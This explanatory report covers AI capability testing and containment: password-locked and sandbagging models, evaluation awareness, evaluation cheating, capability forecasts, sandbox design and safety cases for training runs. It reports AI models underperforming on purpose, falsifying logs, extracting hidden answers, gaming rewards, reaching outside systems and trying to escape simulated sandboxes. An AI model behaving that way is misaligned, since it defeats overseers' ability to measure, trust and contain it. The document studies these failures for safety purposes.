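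### What a sandbox can hold constant

The statements "Astra can solve 2 of these problems" and "Astra can solve 5" are both incomplete without the budget and the number of attempts. A claim that a system lacks a skill also needs its test conditions. "The building system cannot schedule trains" should mean something like "it failed in 100 attempts of ten minutes each, with a written timetable, no way to run code, and its notes erased after every attempt."

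A sandbox's operators can enforce many of these conditions. They can cap computing power and running time, limit the number of attempts and copies, erase stored notes, withhold a code interpreter and choose what the system reads. These controls make the system less capable in the sandbox than its parameters would allow elsewhere. But they can fail in ways that are easy to overlook, since a system that can write files has a memory even if nobody meant to give it one, and a system that can run code can build its own tools.

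These conditions are not part of the parameters. If someone copies the parameters to another computer, the new operator decides how long the system runs, what it reads and how many copies work at once. A failure under tight conditions is therefore weak evidence of what the copied system could do.

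## How tests and forecasts of AI abilities have held up

To measure an AI system's limits rather than assume them, a developer needs tests that bring out the abilities the system already has and forecasts of when it will gain new ones. Researchers have checked such tests by building models with hidden abilities and seeing whether testers could find them. They have also compared forecasts with what later models did.

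### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers who miss an ability do not usually find out that it was there, so nobody can simply count how often this happens. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned a language model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A tester without the password would see only the weak answers, while the researchers could enter the password and measure what the model could do.

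The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks that needed a long written answer, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of it. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model less. Fine-tuning on solutions in one subject usually recovered performance in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

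The method worked less well when the examples were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their hidden level of ability, however many examples they were given. This matters for testing a system that may be more capable than its makers, because people may be unable to write good enough examples.

Reinforcement learning does not need examples, but the model has to succeed sometimes. In one version, the locked model made 640 attempts in each round and then trained on the best 64. If it succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts, about 94% of rounds would contain no correct answer, and the model would train on 64 wrong ones. In the experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated was very bad at the problems.

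*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which means concealing one's abilities, typically by underperforming on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless a trigger such as a password was present. It also gave models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the second team. The second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by examining the models' answers and internal activity and by varying the prompts. It classified only one model correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

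But training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some honest models improved as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

Demonstrations of tasks the models had not been sandbagging did little to bring out the hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that examples from a subject they had never locked were not very effective. Testers would therefore probably need a correct example of the dangerous task, or of something else the model was hiding in the same way, to bring out a hidden dangerous ability. They would also need to be able to train the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that fine-tuning already brings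 out hidden ability for anyone with access to a model's parameters, but an outside tester who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune the model.

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately taught the models to underperform. If a model hid an ability for its own reasons, the ability might be harder to bring out, or the model might be easier to catch if it wrote those reasons down. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities, although training on examples quickly restored those abilities.

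### Models that recognise a test

Without a password, a sandbagging model would need another way to tell a test from ordinary use. It could use *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that someone is testing it. The best-known measurement comes from a September 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They compared early and late checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run used in training OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They gave the checkpoints alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its makers want. The share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

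In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that November, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (2025) said the later checkpoint also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. He had not expected to see this so soon.

The 20.6% figure does not apply to tests of ability. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that awareness of alignment testing stayed at zero on those tests throughout the run. A broader habit they call *metagaming*, reasoning about how an environment assigns rewards or who might be watching, increased on both kinds of test. They suspect that this habit is generally useful for earning reward, so long training may favour it whatever the tasks are. If so, a closed training world would not prevent it, because the reward is part of that world.

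OpenAI also tested whether a model deliberately underperforms when it has a reason to fail. In one setup, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will have an unwelcome result, such as its developers removing the ability and not releasing the model. Misbehaviour in this setup rose from 1.7% of cases late in capability training to 10.8% in the released version of o3. In another version, a low score would block release instead. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only when high scores had the bad consequence. The setup is artificial because testers do not normally announce that they will punish a good score, but a model that had read about safety testing could infer that a high score might have such consequences.

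A modest chance of sandbagging takes away much of the value of a failed test. Suppose that testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that their test would miss the ability 5% of the time in a model that tries its best. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%.

If a model with the ability would recognise the test and hold back 20% of the time, the chance that it fails rises from 5% to 24% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is about 5.7%. Better prompting or more attempts could reduce the 5%, but even a test that never missed the ability in a cooperative model would leave a 4.8% chance that a model that failed has it. A developer arguing that the model lacks the ability would therefore have to reduce the chance that it holds back.

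It is unclear how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers deleted test-aware reasoning, and less often when they inserted it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October 2026, reviews newer work that suggests a weaker link. According to that review, Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do, and Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These findings could each hold for different models, so testers cannot infer how often a model sandbags from how often it mentions tests.

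A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers examined internal signals in a model called Claude Mythos Preview and detected unstated awareness of being tested in 7.6% of interactions. The model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide because of how the model was trained. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic accidentally let the training signal depend on that reasoning in around 8% of training episodes, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good.

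OpenAI found a similar ambiguity in a test where a model has to decide whether to falsify a log. Between a late checkpoint of o3 and the released version, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The refusal was honest, but it left the developer without an independent assessment.

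### A score that depends on cheating

Even a model that tries hard can make a test uninformative by cheating. METR, a research non-profit, gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating, which it defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

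The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which underestimates a model that could have done the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the test could do little to rule out a very high ability.

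Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That comparison holds only under METR's usual rule, and METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

How to score a cheat depends on what the result will be used to decide. A company deciding whether to let the model write its software should count the cheat as a failure, because the model didn't do the work. Someone deciding whether a sandbox will contain the model should be more interested in the cheat than in the task, because finding a fault in a test environment takes similar skills to escaping from one.

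METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These are reasonable grounds, but they mean the conclusion rested partly on a forecast rather than a measurement. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

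METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved quite openly and that OpenAI noticed, because OpenAI would then probably notice something worse. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of observed cheating would then be hard to interpret without deeper access to the developer's systems.

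### Forecasts compared with results

Forecasters have a mixed record, and it depends on what they were forecasting. At the end of 2024, an organisation called AI Digest began asking people to predict AI progress during 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
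| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for machine learning research and mathematics were almost exactly right, although scores on both benchmarks changed a great deal in a year. Forecasters overestimated scores on software repairs and underestimated them on cybersecurity. Some of those who explained their cybersecurity forecasts had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for fear of scrutiny, so they would have misjudged what companies would report rather than what their models could do.

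These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected this sooner did no better than the rest, so optimism about long-term progress does not explain the group's accuracy. The group did worse at predicting effects outside the benchmarks. It predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning at a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as their country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

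In late 2025, a panel that included top AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers greatly underestimated progress on a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In the institute's earlier research, experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

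The miss is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that no model had solved before. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain any one model's score. Luck is a more likely explanation when many models take the test and only the best score counts. The experts were wrong about the score, but 15 problems are too few to measure exactly how far they misjudged the models' ability.

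The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for a more directly dangerous ability, finding and exploiting security flaws, using a stricter standard of 80% success. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A developer whose models were three doublings short of a dangerous level would have expected to reach it in 24 months under the first estimate, but in about 14 under the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

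AISI could not tell whether these two models marked a faster trend or an isolated jump, partly because it had too few hard tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could estimate only a minimum for its ability. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The published trend therefore understates what someone using more tokens could do.

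The earlier trend did not depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software. The estimate was sound for the models it covered but failed to predict the next two, which shows that a close fit to past results does not guarantee that the next model will follow the trend.

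OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the company's judgement about what its models might enable, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean that users can do more. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI counts this among the risks that forecasters underestimated.

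A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 tested whether language models help novices do biology laboratory work. Of the novices who had help from the models, 5.2% completed a set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who did not. With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it used models from the middle of 2025. It is still good evidence that a model's knowledge does not easily give beginners laboratory skills, but it is less reassuring about experts. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

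### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the most important recent case of an AI ability that exceeded expectations. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose language model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called it "strikingly capable" at computer security in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, posted the same day. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses it to help secure important software.

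Mythos Preview was much better than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 at turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, according to test figures from Anthropic's security team repeated by Claw Times, a news site. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on another 29. The following month, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described this skill as a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They had been most worried that the model could both turn a flaw into a usable component of an attack and combine such components into a complete one. As with Ng's ten-digit lock, part of the jump may reflect steadier progress on the individual steps.

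According to Claw Times, Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to attack computers, and that this ability followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If this is right, developers cannot keep a model weak at attacking computers just by leaving such attacks out of its training goals while they make it a better programmer. The same may be true of a system in a closed world, if the skills that its score rewards are also the ones that an unwanted ability requires.

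Anthropic's statement is a developer's explanation, unaccompanied by an experiment comparing a model trained with security material to one trained without it. "Not explicitly trained" also does not mean that the model had never encountered the subject, since the text and code it learned from presumably contained plenty of information about security flaws. Mythos Preview is therefore strong evidence that a model can exceed the purposes of its training, but it provides little evidence about a system that has never received any facts about real computers.

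Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that outside testing by AISI in April found Claude Mythos better at cybersecurity than any previously available model, but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably without human help. A newer checkpoint that AISI tested later did better, completing one simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

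These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the later results do not overturn AISI's conclusion about well-defended targets. They do show how quickly a test result can go out of date, because a limit that AISI found in one checkpoint did not hold for the next. This happened even though AISI had not changed its view of what the test measured and Anthropic had not announced a new model.

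The jump did not continue at the same rate. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, its June model, scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on developing attacks but only modestly above Mythos Preview. AISI's February trend had led to underestimates of Mythos Preview, but a new trend drawn through the April results might have led to an overestimate of Mythos 5.

Tests also missed some of the model's behaviour. Before Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely as an agent, the company ran a new 24-hour review of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The company had been worried about long tasks on networked machines, which were hard to reproduce in a short review. Nearly all the severe incidents involved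 earlier internal versions, and Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved, though not free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had reached the real systems of outside organisations. The developers had expected the tests to affect only the test environments. Containment can fail because of a setup mistake even when a model is exactly as skilled as its developers expected, so these cases are better evidence that developers were overconfident about containment than that they had underestimated their models.

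## Planning containment and safety tests when abilities are unknown

Developers need to know what an AI system can do before they can choose a container for it. They learn this mostly by running the system, but they need a container to run it safely, even for a safety test. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes this circular problem for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's).

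One example is a system as capable as one of the smartest humans, trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. It would treat the game's bugs as part of its world, as people treat electricity. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. The system might use such bugs to set its score to the largest number the game can store, then look for flaws in the surrounding software that might allow an even higher score. The early steps are realistic, since a simple evolutionary algorithm found a previously unknown scoring bug in Q*bert. The later steps assume human-level ability, but developers who expected only a good Mario player would have had no reason to plan containment for anything more capable.

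Babcock and colleagues therefore want a container that stays secure even if the system is much more intelligent than anyone expected. The container also has to keep test results trustworthy, so the system must not be able to alter its own logs, leave information for the next test or communicate with other experiments on the same hardware. Disconnecting a computer from the internet prevents none of these. In a follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they describe containment as a tool for testing and improving AI systems, and agree with critics that it is not a long-term solution.

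Developers can partly avoid this circular problem by working in stages. An untrained network has no skills, so almost any container will hold it. The developers train it for a while, test it, and estimate the most it could do by the next test. They continue only if the container could hold a system that capable. This works only if they can put an upper bound on what the system might gain between tests. Developers also lose the safe starting point if they begin with an already trained language model, as they usually do for reinforcement learning.

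OpenAI used a version of this approach in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Small runs can reveal faulty safeguards using relatively little compute, but a large run may produce abilities that none of the small ones did.

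### Three ways of planning

Developers can plan around the abilities they have measured, the most dangerous abilities they consider plausible, or the effects they want to prevent regardless of what the system can do.

| Basis of the plan | What it assumes | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ability plus a safety margin | Tests bring out the relevant abilities, and growth between tests stays within the margin | Repeated testing, and pauses when the margin runs out | Hidden abilities and abrupt gains |
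| Worst plausible ability | People can judge what is plausible | Heavy precautions for systems that may not need them | Abilities nobody thought plausible, and staff who work around the precautions |
| Effect limits | Designers know every route to the outside, and the controls work | Less useful systems | Overlooked routes, faulty controls and people who act on the output |

Planning from measured ability takes the fewest resources while systems are weak, and the companies base their capability thresholds on it. It works only if developers have tests for the right abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, self-replication and undermining safeguards as research categories, for which the company was still developing threat models and advanced tests. These abilities are especially important for containment, yet developers'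 measurements of them were the least mature.

To plan for the worst plausible ability, developers have to forecast it rather than measure it. Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they hinder work on the system. Light measures are about as much trouble as using a software library, medium ones make the system noticeably slower or harder to develop, and heavy ones severely reduce its usefulness. For example, letting a system answer only a few multiple-choice questions would make it hard for the system to persuade someone to release it, but also hard for researchers to study it. In 2016 they thought light containment was enough for AI research, but probably not for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

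A team that plans for "plausible" abilities must choose how unlikely a possibility has to be before the team ignores it. Suppose a team thinks its next system has a 90% chance of needing only light containment, a 9% chance of needing medium containment and a 1% chance of needing heavy containment. If the team ignores possibilities below 5%, it will choose medium containment and accept a 1% risk that this isn't enough. That may be reasonable for one project, but if 100 teams each accept an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

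Stricter containment can also be less secure in practice. The 2017 guidelines warn that researchers may break something essential to security to get around an inconvenient restriction. A team that plans for the worst case therefore has to make its precautions usable, so that researchers are less likely to bypass them.

Effect limits seem to remove the need to forecast a system's abilities. However good the building system gets at stacking blocks, it cannot move a crane that nobody has connected to it. Singh and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for machines with learned controllers. If a separate hardware device cuts the power whenever a robot arm leaves a permitted area, engineers can argue that the arm is safe without showing that its controller makes good decisions. They have to show instead that the device detects the arm's position correctly and acts in time. The argument fails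 if the controller and the safety device share a sensor that can be fooled, or if a fault in the controller can delay the stop signal.

Sandboxing software can limit only systems that can't find its remaining flaws. Babcock and colleagues found that researchers had discovered critical flaws in every major sandboxing product within the previous two years. Adding layers helps if their weaknesses are unrelated. If a system has an independent 10% chance of getting through each of three layers, its chance of getting through all three is 0.1%. But if the main uncertainty is the system's skill, and a system that can defeat one layer can defeat the others too, the chance stays close to 10%.

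Developers can combine the three approaches. It makes sense to guard against the worst outcomes by limiting what the system can affect, preferably by leaving out the connection altogether, and to use measured ability to decide how much more access the system should get. Planning for the worst plausible ability is a useful check on both, because the team has to consider what would happen if its measurements were badly wrong.

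### How often to test

Suppose that ability doubles every four months. Over t months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4), which is 1.4 over two months and 2.8 over six. If a system can now do tasks that take an expert 4 hours, and its developers trust the container up to 10 hours, tests every two months would give these results:

| Months from now | Length of task the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours |
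| 2 | 5.7 hours |
| 4 | 8 hours |
| 6 | 11.3 hours |

At month four, the developers can see that the system will probably pass the 10-hour limit before the next test, and can stop in time. If they had planned only one test, at month six, they would find the system already past the limit.

The margin must also cover growth in the AI's abilities while developers strengthen the container, unless they pause training. If they test every two months and need four months to strengthen the container, pausing as soon as a test raises concern cuts the possible growth from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold, but it delays training.

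Four months is close to the doubling times AISI has calculated for time horizons, but those figures compare successive models and don't measure how quickly ability grows within one training run. Suppose a company releases a model four months after its predecessor, with twice the time horizon, and nearly all of the gain came from one month of reinforcement learning. The published trend would show a doubling every four months, even though the time horizon nearly doubled during that one month of training.

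Developers can schedule tests by increases in computing power instead of by time. The first version of OpenAI's framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to Anthropic's policy at the time. It noted that in-context learning had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and argued that something else could change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less. A fivefold increase is about 2.3 doublings, so OpenAI's rule would require at least two tests during one.

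Within a single run, though, the rule allows long gaps between tests. If a run takes 64 days at a steady speed, tests at each doubling might fall on days 8, 16, 32 and 64, leaving the second half without a test until the end. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that typically call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, but "during training" could mean very few tests.

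A model can change noticeably within days. In February 2026, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview gaming its rewards during reinforcement learning, for example by writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned to do this. Although this was a bad habit rather than a new ability, monthly tests might have missed it for weeks. Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo anything a system has already done outside its sandbox.

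However often developers run tests, an AI can abruptly gain an ability between them. Some abilities appear between one checkpoint and the next, at a point in training that varies with the random seed. More frequent tests reduce how long a new ability goes unnoticed, but containment still has to hold during that time. Developers who cannot rule out abrupt gains therefore need limits on what the AI can affect that do not depend on the latest test.

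### Removing the motive to act outside

A system that could act outside its sandbox might have no reason to. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to achieve this with a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI:

1. A computer runs the system in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
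2. The system chooses its actions only to maximise its reward during the current episode.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first, with a reward of 0 for any remaining steps.
4. The system's actions can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when all the rewards for that episode are already fixed.

Gaining power outside would therefore not help the system earn the rewards it is trying to maximise. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be true even if the system knew everything and saw exactly how to gain that power. They expect the system to become far better than people at earning reward, and they do not try to keep it weak.

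The system has to learn how its world works, and it could learn something false. It might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that it could trick someone outside into changing that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the system's experience as well as the truth does. The system cannot tell from its experience alone which is true, for the same reason that training cannot distinguish two systems that behave identically in training.

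Cohen and colleagues' solution makes the system favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. The system's initial confidence in a theory is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the theory needs and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a theory that needs three more cells than another starts with a thousandth of the confidence. A theory in which the outside world affects the current rewards needs memory to model that world during the episode. A harmless theory can model the outside world as frozen until the door opens, so it should need less memory.

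The safety proof relies on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the theories that the system considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory that would give the system a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true one.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the system eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem does not specify how many episodes this will take, so it does not guarantee safety during the first test or any particular later one. The algorithm also requires far too much computation to run, because it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. On a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, the above-median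 programs for larger environments used more memory.

Current training methods don't guarantee that a system will care only about its current episode, or about reward at all, so developers can't use the result to certify a modern AI system. They can still apply a useful principle from it by not making any reward depend on events outside the sandbox. Training would then at least not directly reinforce attempts to influence those events.

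BoMAI can still affect the world through the operator, who leaves the room after reading its answers. Cohen and colleagues accept that the system has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They do not consider this dangerous, because people could discover the mistakes and adjust the procedure. That reasoning seems sound for a wrong answer to a puzzle, but less so for advice that people would act on before they could check it.

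### What a sandbox test can establish

Singh and colleagues recommend stating a test result together with its conditions: in this sandbox, with these controls and measurements, the system behaved in this way on the cases tested. A claim about behaviour outside needs further support. Suppose the building system has built 1,000 simulated bridges without a collapse, and its developers want to let it operate a real crane. Singh and colleagues list six kinds of assumption that they would have to justify:

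- **Fidelity.** The simulated blocks and cables behave like real ones in the ways that matter.
- **Coverage.** The tests included the winds, loads and faults that a building site will have.
- **Observability.** The instruments recorded near-collapses as well as collapses.
- **Containment.** The developers had bounded the harm that could happen during testing.
- **Transfer.** Results in the simulation have matched results with real cranes.
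- **Governance.** The right people can examine the records and use them in the decision.

One approach is to rate the evidence on each point that a claim needs as strong, moderate, weak or absent, and then limit the whole claim to the lowest rating. For example, a language-model agent may do well in a sandbox of imitation websites and tools, where researchers can observe everything and repeat every run. If nobody has tested how well containment works with real accounts, the result supports only the claim that the agent can complete tasks with the tools in the sandbox, not the claim that it is safe to use with real accounts. Even a million more sandbox runs would not raise the rating of the safety claim, because they would only add to evidence that was already strong.

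The rule sets a ceiling and does not estimate a probability of safety. Strong ratings on every point would not prove that a system is safe, because problems can arise from how the parts interact. The rule still helps a team plan by showing which missing evidence to collect next.

Sandbox tests usually give better evidence that a system has an ability than that it will behave well. If a system breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, it could probably break into similar real networks. But a system that leaves the copy alone might still attack a real network, because it may have recognised the test, or the sandbox may have lacked whatever would lead it to attack.

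Anthropic has tested for misbehaviour without giving a model any real tools. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed environments in which cheating could earn rewards, then put it in scenarios where a second language model made up the result of every action. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

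This partly avoids the circular problem, because nothing the model attacked was real. But the experiment measured only what the model was willing to do, not whether its attacks would have worked. A model that realised the results were invented might also have behaved differently.

### Safety cases for training runs

Developers originally focused their safety cases on release, but a system of unknown ability can be dangerous before then. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counted training and fine-tuning as development.

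OpenAI took up this idea after the incidents of summer 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities at each level make it hard for such cases to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

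Under the proposal, someone from another team writes a dissenting report on holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review it. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, each of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs. This process is a better basis for a decision than a single test score because it requires people to state their assumptions and lets new evidence overturn them. However, the reviewers with vetoes work for the company that wants to train the model.

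The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. The guidelines recommend testing sandboxes with checkpoints from the training run, "subject to a safety analysis". This raises the circular problem again, because someone has to decide that a checkpoint is safe enough to attack the sandbox before knowing whether the sandbox can contain it.

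Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it changed its testing practices in August. The company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, then resumed them under new rules. Testers must now verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

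The second sandbox needs checking too, but the series of checks does not have to go on forever. It is easiest to end at a layer simple enough for people to verify without the model's help. The inner sandbox is complicated because the model needs tools and somewhere to run code, but the outer one can be much simpler. People can check a machine with no network connection more easily than software that has to allow some actions and block others.

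Some of Anthropic's other rules address ordinary mistakes. Testers should confirm that each task is solvable, because models often look for other routes when it is not. Testers should also tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. A model wrongly told that it has no access might treat real systems as part of a simulation.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if the company fully carried it out. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also says it believes that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that developers should not rely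 on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. The company depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave.

These precautions take computing power and time. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September. It also describes a new control system that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. A fast stop reduces only the harm a system can do after people notice a problem.

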